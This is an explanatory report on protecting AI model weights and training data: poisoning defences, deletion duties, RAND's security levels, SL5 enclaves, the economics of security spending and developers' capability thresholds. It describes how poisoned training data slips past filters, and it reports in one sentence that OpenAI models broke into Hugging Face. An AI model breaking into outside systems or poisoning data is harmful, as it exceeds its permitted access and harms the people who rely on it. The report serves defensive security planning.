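1. A download program puts new data in quarantine, a storage area that no training job can read. The program can add files there but has no access to finished datasets. If the supplier has published a hash of the file, the program checks it and discards the file if it doesn't match.
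2. Screening programs open the files on machines without an internet connection, because the files may contain malicious code. They remove duplicates and personal details, and flag text with unusual patterns for staff to inspect.
3. The system records where each item came from, when it arrived, and which licence or consent covers it.
4. A separate account copies the accepted items into a numbered release, hashes them and signs the list. Nobody edits a release afterwards. A correction goes into a new release, signed by the person who made it.
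5. A training job gets read-only access to one release and checks its signature before starting. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.
6. A log records which run used which release and in what order it read the data.

Suppose a developer learns in March that a contractor's deliveries from the previous July contained poisoned data. The records of origin identify the affected items, and the log shows which models were trained on them. Without these records, the developer would have to suspect every model it had trained since July.

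Keeping old releases takes less storage than keeping a full copy of each, because the system can store each unchanged file once. If a release takes up 80 terabytes and 5 percent of it changes every month, twelve monthly releases need 80 + 11 × 4 = 124 terabytes, compared with 960 for twelve full copies.

Screening is the weakest stage, and a signature protects any poisoned documents that the filters miss along with the rest of the data. Reading samples won't find much either. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. A team that read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

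Web text is especially hard to check because there is no trustworthy original to compare it with. The agencies suggest accepting an item, such as a picture and its caption, only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker has to poison all of them. This would discard most rare items, including much of what makes web text useful. The agencies describe filtering at this scale as "a best-effort endeavor".

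The filtering program needs protection too. Anyone who can change it can let chosen documents through or quietly drop others, so changes to it should require a second person's approval.

### When the law requires deletion

Append-only stores and locked copies make it harder for a company to erase data when it has to. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in certain circumstances require a company to erase their personal data, and the company normally has one month to act on a request. A company may also have to destroy data it obtained unlawfully. In a 2025 settlement with authors, Anthropic agreed to destroy pirated book files it had downloaded.

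NSA, CISA and FBI recommend an append-only signed database "where feasible" but note that owners may need to delete older material. They do not say how to reconcile the two. One way to reduce the conflict is to make only the list of hashes append-only and keep the data in storage that permits deletion. The owner can still prove that the remaining files are unchanged. But a hash of something short, such as a phone number, can reveal the original, since a computer can quickly hash every possible phone number and look for a match. The owner should therefore use a hash that depends on a secret key.

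Short locks also make deletion easier. If each locked copy expires after two weeks, the company can delete the record from its live systems immediately and wait for the copies to expire. But the company then has only two weeks to notice sabotage before its last good copy expires.

Destroying a key, the method suggested earlier for old weights, can also erase one person's data from locked copies if each user has a separate key:

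1. The system generates a random key for each user and encrypts that user's records before they go into any locked or offline copy.
2. It keeps the keys in a separate table that permits deletion. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100 million users take up 3.2 gigabytes.
3. When a user asks for erasure, the company deletes the key from the table and from every backup of the table.

The keys have to be random. If the system calculates each one from a master key and the user's account number, anyone with the master key can recalculate a deleted key. Using one key for each source of purchased or scraped data also lets a company comply with an order to delete one supplier's data by destroying a single key.

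As with the keys for weights, losing the table would make all the records unreadable. The table therefore needs backups, but they have to expire, because an old backup would still contain the keys of people who had asked for erasure. Backups that expire after two weeks would leave a company enough time to meet the GDPR's usual deadline. A regulator might question whether unreadable data count as erased, since an earlier copy of the key would unlock them.

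Destroying an encryption key doesn't erase copies that the system has already decrypted. To erase a person's data, the company also has to remove their text from training releases and build new ones. It needs a list of erased records, identified by number rather than by name, so that restoring an old backup doesn't bring them back. Web text is harder to erase because one page may mention dozens of people and the company usually has no index of who appears where.

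The model may also have memorised some of the erased text. The pipeline's log can show which models were trained on it, but the only certain way to remove its influence is to retrain them without it. Researchers are working on machine unlearning, which adjusts the weights to remove the effect of particular examples, but it is difficult to prove that a large model has lost the information.

Sometimes the duty to delete also covers the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the models it had developed with its users' photos. A developer that kept such a model on write-once tape would have to destroy the tape or the model's encryption key, because files on write-once tape cannot be deleted.

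## The five security levels

RAND designed its five security levels to help companies judge which attackers their combined security measures would stop. Such measures include encrypting weights, capping outgoing data and vetting staff. Each level includes everything in the levels below, plus the measures that should stop one class of attacker. Which level a given model needs is a separate decision.

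### How RAND built the scale

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, including eight senior security staff. The others were six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two experts on insider threats. With their help, RAND described each class of attacker by the number of people, the time and the money behind a single operation.

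| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One capable hacker | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Large hacking infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover |
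| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access from decades of work |

Insiders also belong to OC3. They have less money and skill than a criminal gang, but they start with access that the gang would have to gain. Attackers' budgets grow tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5.

RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could reach the weights, in nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, hard-to-get access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. RAND included a method if it found evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it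 was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. On RAND's scale, 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 percent. The experts revised the scores over several rounds and met in workshops to argue about them. RAND settled on a rough centre of opinion instead of a strict average, and it ignored claims that known cases contradicted. Five of the 38 routes show the range:

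| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or recruiting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Even amateurs have a 20 to 40 percent chance of exploiting a badly protected extra copy of the weights, and a state's chance is above 80 percent. Only the most capable states could take over the site by military force, and even they have just a 20 to 40 percent chance of succeeding.

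A defence belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the route it blocks. SL1 covers ten routes, SL2 adds five, SL3 fourteen, SL4 eight and SL5 one, the military takeover. Criminal gangs and insiders can therefore use 29 of the 38 routes, and SL3 is the biggest step up for a defender. RAND's text counts eight routes that only OC4 and OC5 can use, but its table shows nine.

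RAND adjusted the levels after further talks with the experts, so the levels do not always follow the rule. For example, amateurs score 2 on extra copies, which would put strict control of copies in SL1, but that control first appears in SL2.

The rule treats a score of 1 as infeasible, although it can mean a nearly one in five chance of success. If ten criminal groups each had a 10 percent chance of succeeding by such a route, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. But success only brings the attacker closer to the weights, and a theft usually takes several steps. If three steps each have a 60 percent chance of success, all three succeed only 22 percent of the time. The scores also assume an ordinary technology company with roughly SL1 protection. They help a company decide which defences to build, but they don't measure how well an SL3 or SL4 company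 would resist attack.

### What each level adds

SL1 is close to what a company gets by renting from a large cloud provider and keeping its software up to date. The company encrypts the weights with a key of at least 128 bits and requires two-factor authentication for staff with sensitive access. RAND advises companies at this level to buy standard security products, because products built in-house are more likely to introduce new vulnerabilities than to fix known ones. It expects SL1 to stop only the least capable attackers.

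At SL2 the weights exist only on servers, never on laptops, and a key management system holds all the keys. An accredited outside firm has to test the system before the company may consider it secure, and a qualified team is on call day and night. Most of the other requirements are ordinary good security practices, applied without gaps. RAND calls central storage critical at this level because a company can't restrict or monitor copies it has lost track of. But its detailed benchmark allows untracked copies on internal servers until SL3 if they meet the same rules. SL2 doesn't address the threat from insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

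Designers of an SL3 system have to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access, perhaps as an employee or through a flaw nobody else knows about. SL3 is the first level to require the restricted interfaces, joint approvals and short access lists described earlier. The company moves the weights to machines that it shares with no other organisation and that don't run any less secure software. No outside service may access the weights. Every six months, the company screens employees who have access to them, and any supplier who could reach sensitive material has to be as secure as the company.

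SL3 companies also hire an elite team of outside hackers and give them employee credentials and the source code to find out what a dishonest employee could do. RAND suggests setting decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee uses. Anyone who opens the copy sets off an alarm, though many experts think decoys don't work.

At SL4 the company relies on special hardware at the critical points, rather than on software and general-purpose machines. It keeps the weights in a protected set-up, which can be a single machine or a whole data centre. Every connection to the outside passes through a simple device that can't run arbitrary programs. A physical bottleneck, such as a low-capacity cable, limits the total amount of data that can leave. RAND's example limit is 5 percent of the weights' size per year. It suggests 1 percent at SL3, but that limit applies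 only to researchers who run their own code, while the SL4 limit covers all traffic.

Even so, a popular model seems unlikely to stay under that limit. For a trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter, 5 percent is 25 gigabytes a year, or about 12.5 billion tokens at 2 bytes each. The rough estimate given earlier for OpenAI was 2 trillion tokens a day, so one day's output would be 160 times the yearly limit. Producing that much within the limit would take more than 58,000 protected set-ups, each with its own copy of the weights. RAND admits that the right figure needs more research. For now, an SL4 limit looks practical for a model that few people use, or for one whose owner compresses the answers heavily and accepts a much higher cap.

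At SL4, RAND also calls for confidential computing on hardware that resists physical attack, generates and keeps its own key, and runs only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. Commercial AI chips still lack the physical protection, so a developer cannot buy everything SL4 requires. Other measures cost less. Changes to access-control code wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who takes over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. The company also runs a program alongside the weights that repeatedly tries to reach the internet. If it ever connects, the isolation has failed. The security team can veto product decisions, and the company vets its investors in case one of them applies pressure.

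At SL5, training and any research that needs direct access to the weights take place on a completely isolated network. Several people have to approve anything that leaves, and it travels on media that can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. RAND caps the total at 50 gigabytes a month, or 600 gigabytes a year. A trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter takes up only 500 gigabytes, so the cap alone would not prevent a slow theft of a model this size. Reviewers would also have to notice that they were approving the release of weights.

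Customers can't reach a model on an isolated network, so RAND proposes serving them through a sealed, tamper-proof device modelled on the hardware security module. The device would hold the weights themselves, not just their key. It could answer questions and fine-tune the model but would have no way to output the weights. Developers had yet to invent such a device in 2024, and RAND thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

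The following table compares some of the requirements. Each level keeps the requirements of the one below unless it tightens them.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Mostly in a commercial cloud | On servers only | In a few central locations | In isolated set-ups with capped connections | On an isolated network or in sealed devices |
| Time to install security updates on staff devices | Two weeks | 7 days | 2 days if critical | As SL3 | As SL3 |
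| Security team | May be one person | Someone on call at all hours | At least two dozen people, or 5 percent of staff if that is more | About 100 people | As SL4 |
| Team members who have dealt with state-level attackers | None required | None required | At least one | At least ten | As SL4 |
| Independent layers of defence | None required | None required | 2 | 4 | 8 |

### Independent layers

In the last row of the table, RAND calls layers independent if each should remain secure even after an attacker has completely defeated all the others. Encryption with a key kept in separate hardware could count as one layer and a low-capacity cable as another, because an intruder who obtains the key still needs years to move the file. Testers have to attack every layer separately, and if one fails they treat the whole system as insecure, even if the rest would have stopped the thief.

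The number of layers grows because states hold stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and any layer may contain one. If an attacker has an even chance of breaking each layer, two layers let the attacker through 25 percent of the time, four about 6 percent and eight about 0.4 percent. As with backup copies, a shared weakness limits the benefit. A 1 percent chance that one flaw or one bribed administrator defeats all eight layers raises the eight-layer figure to about 1.4 percent.

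### From a scale to standards

In 2024 RAND said that its levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An auditor would struggle to check an instruction as vague as "strong access management tools". RAND and a group called the SL5 Task Force have since turned parts of the scale into something closer to a checklist. Both started from NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that American government agencies use.

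Many controls in the catalogue leave details for each organisation to fill in. One requires two people to authorise certain actions, but lets each organisation decide which actions. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues tell organisations to concentrate on actions that involve the protected models or the keys to them. They also require at least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. An auditor can check whether a company follows that rule.

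RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, contains 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders (OC3). RAND says a company can put them in place step by step within six to twelve months. The controls cover 31 attack routes. The 2024 scores would put only 29 within reach of OC3, so RAND has presumably revised its list or its scores.

A month earlier, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) had extended the scale from weights to research ideas, with 44 attack routes and five separate levels for ideas. These ideas are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and an employee can reveal one in a short chat or by leaving a screen visible. Central storage and output limits therefore protect ideas much less effectively than weights.

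The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project that brings together AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. About 100 people worked on the technical side of its draft. The acknowledgements include the heads of security at OpenAI and several Anthropic employees, but don't imply their endorsement. Thiergart and colleagues list 43 controls in ten families. This is fewer than RAND lists for SL3 because the draft covers only what takes years to prepare: buildings, hardware and trained staff. The aim is for a developer to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to have SL5 running within six months of choosing to adopt it.

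### Weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues put two boundaries around the weights. The outer one surrounds the SL5 network, which has no connection to the outside world but may link several buildings, including offices. The inner one surrounds each weight enclave, which contains only the systems that need to read the weights directly to train, run, fine-tune or examine the model. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing data should stop the weights from leaving even if every other measure fails.

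Under the draft, code may run inside an enclave only after the organisation has tested and signed it, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. This would make work harder for interpretability researchers, who tend to try something, look at the result and try again, because each new attempt would have to be tested and signed.

AI models that do research write and run far more code than people can review. The draft therefore places their experiments in confined machines on the wider network, outside the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues leave measures aimed specifically at misaligned or compromised models for later versions.

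Only employees who have passed the highest of five levels of vetting may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues describe this vetting programme as the closest private companies can come to government security clearances. They aren't sure it is close enough, and ask whether companies would need information or legal powers from the state to detect a well-prepared spy.

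The strict isolation makes sense for the intended case, a company whose best model earns more by developing its successor than by serving customers. It works much less well for a model that millions of people use over the internet, because they can't reach the isolated network.

The biggest unsolved problem is training across several sites. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and any data above its outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives. When two sites train a model together, they normally exchange a gradient for every weight at every step. For a trillion-parameter model at 2 bytes per number, one set of gradients takes up 2 terabytes. If a step lasted ten seconds, each site would have to send 200 gigabytes per second. There would be 8,640 steps in a day, and a courier who delivered one set of gradients a day would cover only one of them.

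Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might do reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) separately and combine their results once a day using drives carried between them, and they ask for other ideas. An encrypted cable would be much faster, if anyone can secure one against the most capable states. If neither approach works, a developer whose model is too large for any single site would have to use a smaller model or give up SL5.

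### Theft comes before destruction

RAND's 2024 scale covers only theft, though one SL3 measure comes close to protecting integrity. This measure has the company keep a read-only master copy of all the software that guards the weights and frequently compare the running programs with that copy. RAND notes that companies could extend this method to the integrity of the whole system, but doesn't require them to.

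The new SL3 controls may or may not add protection against loss. RAND's summary of them mentions criminals and insiders but not backups. The contingency planning controls in NIST's catalogue cover backups, alternative storage sites and recovery. A company that adopts the 262 controls should check whether they include these, and add them if they don't. SL3 is supposed to stop attackers such as extortion gangs, which are at least as likely to lock up files as to sell them.

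Thiergart and colleagues name confidentiality, integrity and availability as aims, but their draft has few controls for availability so far because contingency planning isn't one of its ten control families. They intend to base later versions on existing government standards for sensitive systems, which do include backups. For now, they let an organisation choose its building standards according to whether it fears only theft or also sabotage. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, but an owner can set up a second enclave elsewhere and keep a copy of the weights there if staff carry it over on encrypted drives.

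### The dispute over the highest levels

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed over the details of SL3, which some wanted a little stricter and others a little looser. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states. The most controversial measures were those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

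RAND's scores conflict with the view that SL3 is enough. Nine routes are feasible only for states, and SL3 isn't designed to block them. Planting a job candidate, for example, has a 40 to 60 percent chance of success for an ordinary state operation and more than 80 percent for a top-priority one. Background checks at SL3 would catch some of these candidates, but probably not one whose false history an intelligence agency has spent years building. One could still defend SL3 by rejecting the scores, and the experts disagreed most about the routes that only states use.

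The opposite view, that RAND's scores are too low for states, is harder to refute because the evidence is secret. RAND gives several reasons to think it is true. States may have methods unknown to outside experts, and they can reuse their tools. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but an agency that already has it can attack one more company for almost nothing. Governments can also act more openly on their own soil, and RAND expects companies to have a much harder time in countries where intelligence services do so.

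Still, a defence can be worth having even if it fails against the strongest attackers. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. If SL4 measures force a state to use one of its few OC5 operations on a model, it may decide to use that operation on something else. This argument weakens as models become more valuable, because states will be more willing to use an OC5 operation on them.

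The experts also agreed more about which measures belong in each level than about which ones contribute most to security. A company that can afford only half of SL4 therefore can't use the scale to decide which half to buy. RAND recommends fully implementing one level before paying for the next, except where later measures take so long that work on them has to begin early.

### Where developers stand

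No outsider can say with confidence which level a particular developer has reached. The Financial Times and the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* both put leading developers at roughly SL3. In its report on algorithmic insights, RAND says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower levels. None of these assessments comes with a published audit.

Anthropic's own statements suggest a slightly lower level. Its Risk Report doesn't claim that the company's security can stop sophisticated insiders, whereas SL3 is supposed to cover insiders. Anthropic may still have most of the SL3 measures in place, because the level covers very different kinds of attackers and some measures work against only one kind.

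A rating of "roughly SL3" is vague. It may mean that a company has taken most of the listed measures or that it could stop a criminal gang, and either can be true without the other. RAND says that judging whether a real system meets a level is difficult and even controversial, and it accepts that a company may reach the same goal by other means. It also warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. An assessor can count how many of the 262 controls a company has, but a company with 250 may be less secure than one with 240 if the 12 it lacks include control of extra copies.

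The evidence about SL5 is clearer. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5 and probably won't before AI systems can automate AI research. The group exists to promote SL5, so it has an interest in stressing the shortfall. But RAND also considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, and no developer appears to claim to have reached it.

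The timing looks tight even on the group's own plan. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and SL5 is mainly meant to protect these models. They aim for readiness in 2028 or 2029, and a developer would then need up to six months to switch to SL5. If both dates hold, the first such model could spend a year or longer under weaker protection.

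## Matching the security level to the model

Most models don't need SL5. A developer that guarded every experiment as closely as its best model would waste money and its researchers' time, so it has to decide which level each model justifies. That depends on what the owner and everyone else would lose if the model were stolen or destroyed.

### Three measures of value

The cost to replace a model is what the owner would pay to train it again, plus the cost of the delay. It measures the damage from destruction, and a good backup reduces it to the cost of restoring the files. A model's commercial value is the profit the owner makes because rivals don't have it. Theft reduces this profit even though the owner still has the files. The harm if the model is stolen is the damage that the thief, or anyone who gets the files from the thief, could do to other people.

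A model can score high on one measure and low on another, as these invented examples show:

| Model | Cost to replace | Commercial value | Harm if stolen | Main need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's best product | High | High | Depends on its abilities | Secrecy and backups |
| A half-finished training run | High | None yet | Usually low | Backups |
| A small model that designs viruses | Low | Low | Very high | Secrecy and few copies |
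| A published open-weight model | High | Varies | None, since anyone can download it | Signatures that expose altered copies |

The cost to replace is the easiest of the three to estimate but a poor guide to how much protection a model needs against theft. The virus model might cost less to train than an engineer's salary and still be the most dangerous file in the company. The cost also falls quickly. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a $100 million model two years later would take $12.5 million of computing power, even if chips got no cheaper.

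### How much to spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published the best-known model of security spending in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Let *L* be the loss from a breach, *v* its probability under existing security, and *S*(*z*) its probability after the owner spends a further amount *z*. The owner's net gain is

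(*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*.

She should keep spending as long as the next dollar reduces her expected loss by more than a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed diminishing returns and found that, for two broad families of *S*, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss *vL*.

A simple case shows where this number comes from. Suppose every extra dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk, so that *S*(*z*) = *v* e^(−*kz*), where a larger *k* means more effective security. The best amount to spend is then ln(*kvL*)/*k*. Dividing this by the expected loss, *vL*, gives ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kvL*. This share is largest when *x* = *e*, where it equals 1/*e*.

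If a theft would cost the owner $1 billion and has a 10 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is $100 million and the owner should spend at most $37 million on security. The right amount within that limit depends on how well security works. The first column of the table gives the cost of removing 63 percent of the remaining risk.

| Cost of removing 63% of the risk | Best spend | Remaining risk |
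|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $23 million | 1% |
| $37 million | $37 million | 3.7% |
| $75 million | $22 million | 7.5% |
| $100 million or more | Nothing | 10% |

The 37 percent is therefore only an upper limit. An owner whose security is very effective needs to spend less, and one whose security barely works is better off not spending the money.

Now suppose the theft would also cost other people $10 billion. The total loss is $11 billion, the expected loss is $1.1 billion, and the ceiling on spending rises to about $400 million. The owner still bears only her own $1 billion, so she has no private reason to spend more than $37 million. Nevo gives an example in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Liability, regulation, or customers who insist on better security could make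 the company pay for some of the harm to others.

The ceiling holds only under certain conditions. In 2006, Jan Willemson constructed an example that meets Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions but justifies spending up to 50 percent of the expected loss. With slightly looser assumptions, the figure can approach 100 percent. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the ceiling holds if each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

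High-level security often breaks that condition, because an isolated data centre with one forgotten connection may protect nothing. Suppose a sealed building costs $80 million and cuts the risk of a $1 billion loss from 10 percent to 1 percent, while a half-finished one doesn't reduce the risk at all. Completing the building cuts the expected loss from $100 million to $10 million, so it is worth paying for even though it costs 80 percent of the original expected loss.

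Under the model, a 10 percent chance of losing $1 billion is also no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. A company that would go bankrupt after a theft, or a government worried about an epidemic, may reasonably spend more than the expected loss on security. The cost of a building that protects a new AI model every year for a decade should be compared with ten years of expected losses.

### Capability thresholds

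Nobody has good figures for *L* or *v* when the asset is a frontier model, so developers use a simpler rule based on the harm if stolen. A capability threshold is a dangerous ability which, once a model has it, triggers stricter safeguards. It works like this:

1. The developer picks a kind of harm, such as a biological attack, and describes what a model would have to be able to do to contribute seriously to it.
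2. It decides in advance how much security such a model needs.
3. It tests new models, preferably with tests that give a warning some time before a model has the full ability.
4. Senior staff decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. If they can't rule it out, they can apply the safeguards as a precaution.
5. The developer puts the security in place before it continues training or releases the model. If the security isn't ready, the model is supposed to wait.

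*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea of such policies with the evaluation group METR in 2023, describes them as a way to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that has publicly said that training a certain model without certain protections is unsafe has a strong reason to finish those protections on time.

The table compares the main thresholds that three developers tie to security. The Google DeepMind entries come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

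| Developer | Ability | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Its existing protections, called ASL-3 |
| Anthropic | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses; roughly SL4 if the whole industry takes part |
| Anthropic | Replacing all its researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Research into extreme security and monitoring of all internal development; roughly SL4 if the whole industry takes part |
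| OpenAI | Finding unknown flaws in secure systems, or attacking well-protected targets, with little or no human help | Isolated testing, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection of weights, more monitoring |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially helping someone cause mass casualties | SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerating AI research | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automating AI research at a competitive cost | SL4 |

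The Anthropic entries come from the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Since a rewrite in February, the company has kept separate lists of what it plans to do by itself and what it thinks every developer should do. It says it can't commit to the second, stricter list alone, because if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

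In this policy, SL4 also depends on which potential attackers are bound by a credible safety regime. Anthropic would match the security to the strongest plausible attackers who aren't, so developers inside the regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

The research threshold has been hard to define, and Anthropic has revised it twice since February. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if computing power and better methods together normally give a ninefold gain each year, the gain would have to be 81-fold.

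It is also difficult to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that such conclusions were becoming harder to reach and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

The OpenAI entry gives the company's definition of "Critical" cyber ability, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI introduced the listed measures while developing Astra, the first model for which it could not rule out that level. They are more specific than its earlier promises. Nevo complained in 2025 that OpenAI's framework didn't commit to any concrete security measure, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. But the new list still doesn't specify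 which class of attacker the measures should stop, so nobody outside OpenAI can match it to one of RAND's levels.

Google DeepMind's entries are the easiest to compare with RAND's scale, and they show how much developers disagree. DeepMind recommends only SL2 for a model that could help cause mass casualties. Nevo objects that SL2 would not stop crime syndicates or insiders.

A lower security level can make sense if theft is an unlikely route to the harm. Anthropic used this argument in May 2025, when it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 has to stop. It reasoned that the danger from known weapons comes from large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, and that a method of bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is weaker if the thief publishes the weights,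 because a company can fix a flaw in its own service but can't undo a leak like LLaMA's.

### Who decides, and what happens if security is late

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the company's risk assessments and decide whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission. If their case rests largely on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind leaves approval to internal councils. In all three cases, the people who decide work for or oversee a company that would lose money from a delay.

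Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The current policy requires a delay in only two situations, both of which concern models that have crossed the research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It then delays until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
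- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It then delays until its own protection is at least as good.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

The most likely situation is probably a close race in which some competitors are careless, and neither commitment covers that. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, is more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow, but worries that other developers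 will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Both have a point, since the old promise might have failed under pressure, but it let outsiders recognise a breach, which is much harder with the new one.

OpenAI's 2025 framework was stricter on paper. It called for development to stop if a model reached the Critical level before OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. The framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach called for a response plan, which could include a pause but didn't have to.

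Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's rule. In August 2026, OpenAI paused all work on the model that did not meet the new security requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI classified the model as Critical. It began releasing Astra two days later but limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group. The pauses show that a threshold can delay a valuable model, though only by weeks. However, they came after an earlier set of OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, so the threshold may not have been the only cause.

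Securing a model too late is worse than adding a product safeguard too late. A developer can withdraw a product but can't recover stolen weights, and a spy may copy them while the model is still an ordinary experiment. The developer therefore has to predict the model's abilities and put the right security in place before training begins.

### The case for starting early

The strictest security takes longer to build than a new model. Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, argues that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems against hostile states, the United States would still be years away from being able to do it. He proposes a government-led sprint of two to three years to make SL5 possible. It would address theft, tampering and sabotage through work on hardware, software, staff, buildings and day-to-day security operations.

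Government agencies would fund tamper-resistant chips and trace the origin of every component. They might also stockpile critical parts, as the country does with oil. Intelligence agencies would test the companies' systems by attacking them four times a year, using methods that private testers can't match. Nevo suggests first building small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these sites could also house models that turn out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it does with its national laboratories.

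The Gordon-Loeb model helps to explain why no company is likely to build such sites by itself. If they cost $30 billion, the 37 percent ceiling means that the expected loss must be at least $82 billion to justify the spending. With a 10 percent chance of theft over the sites' lifetime, the loss from a theft would have to exceed $800 billion. If the ceiling doesn't apply because partial security is useless, that loss would still have to be at least $300 billion. Harm on that scale would fall mostly on people outside the company. Nevo adds that a company is at a disadvantage if it pays for strict security and its rivals don't.

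His main argument is for developing the tools now and deciding later whether the country should use them. Suppose early preparation costs $2 billion, shortens the wait for SL5 from three years to one, and has a 20 percent chance of being needed. It pays for itself if each year without adequate protection would cost more than $5 billion. These numbers are invented, but they show that preparation can be worthwhile even if it will probably be unnecessary. This reasoning supports the studies, pilots and chip designs better than the full-scale sites, which are too expensive to build just in case.

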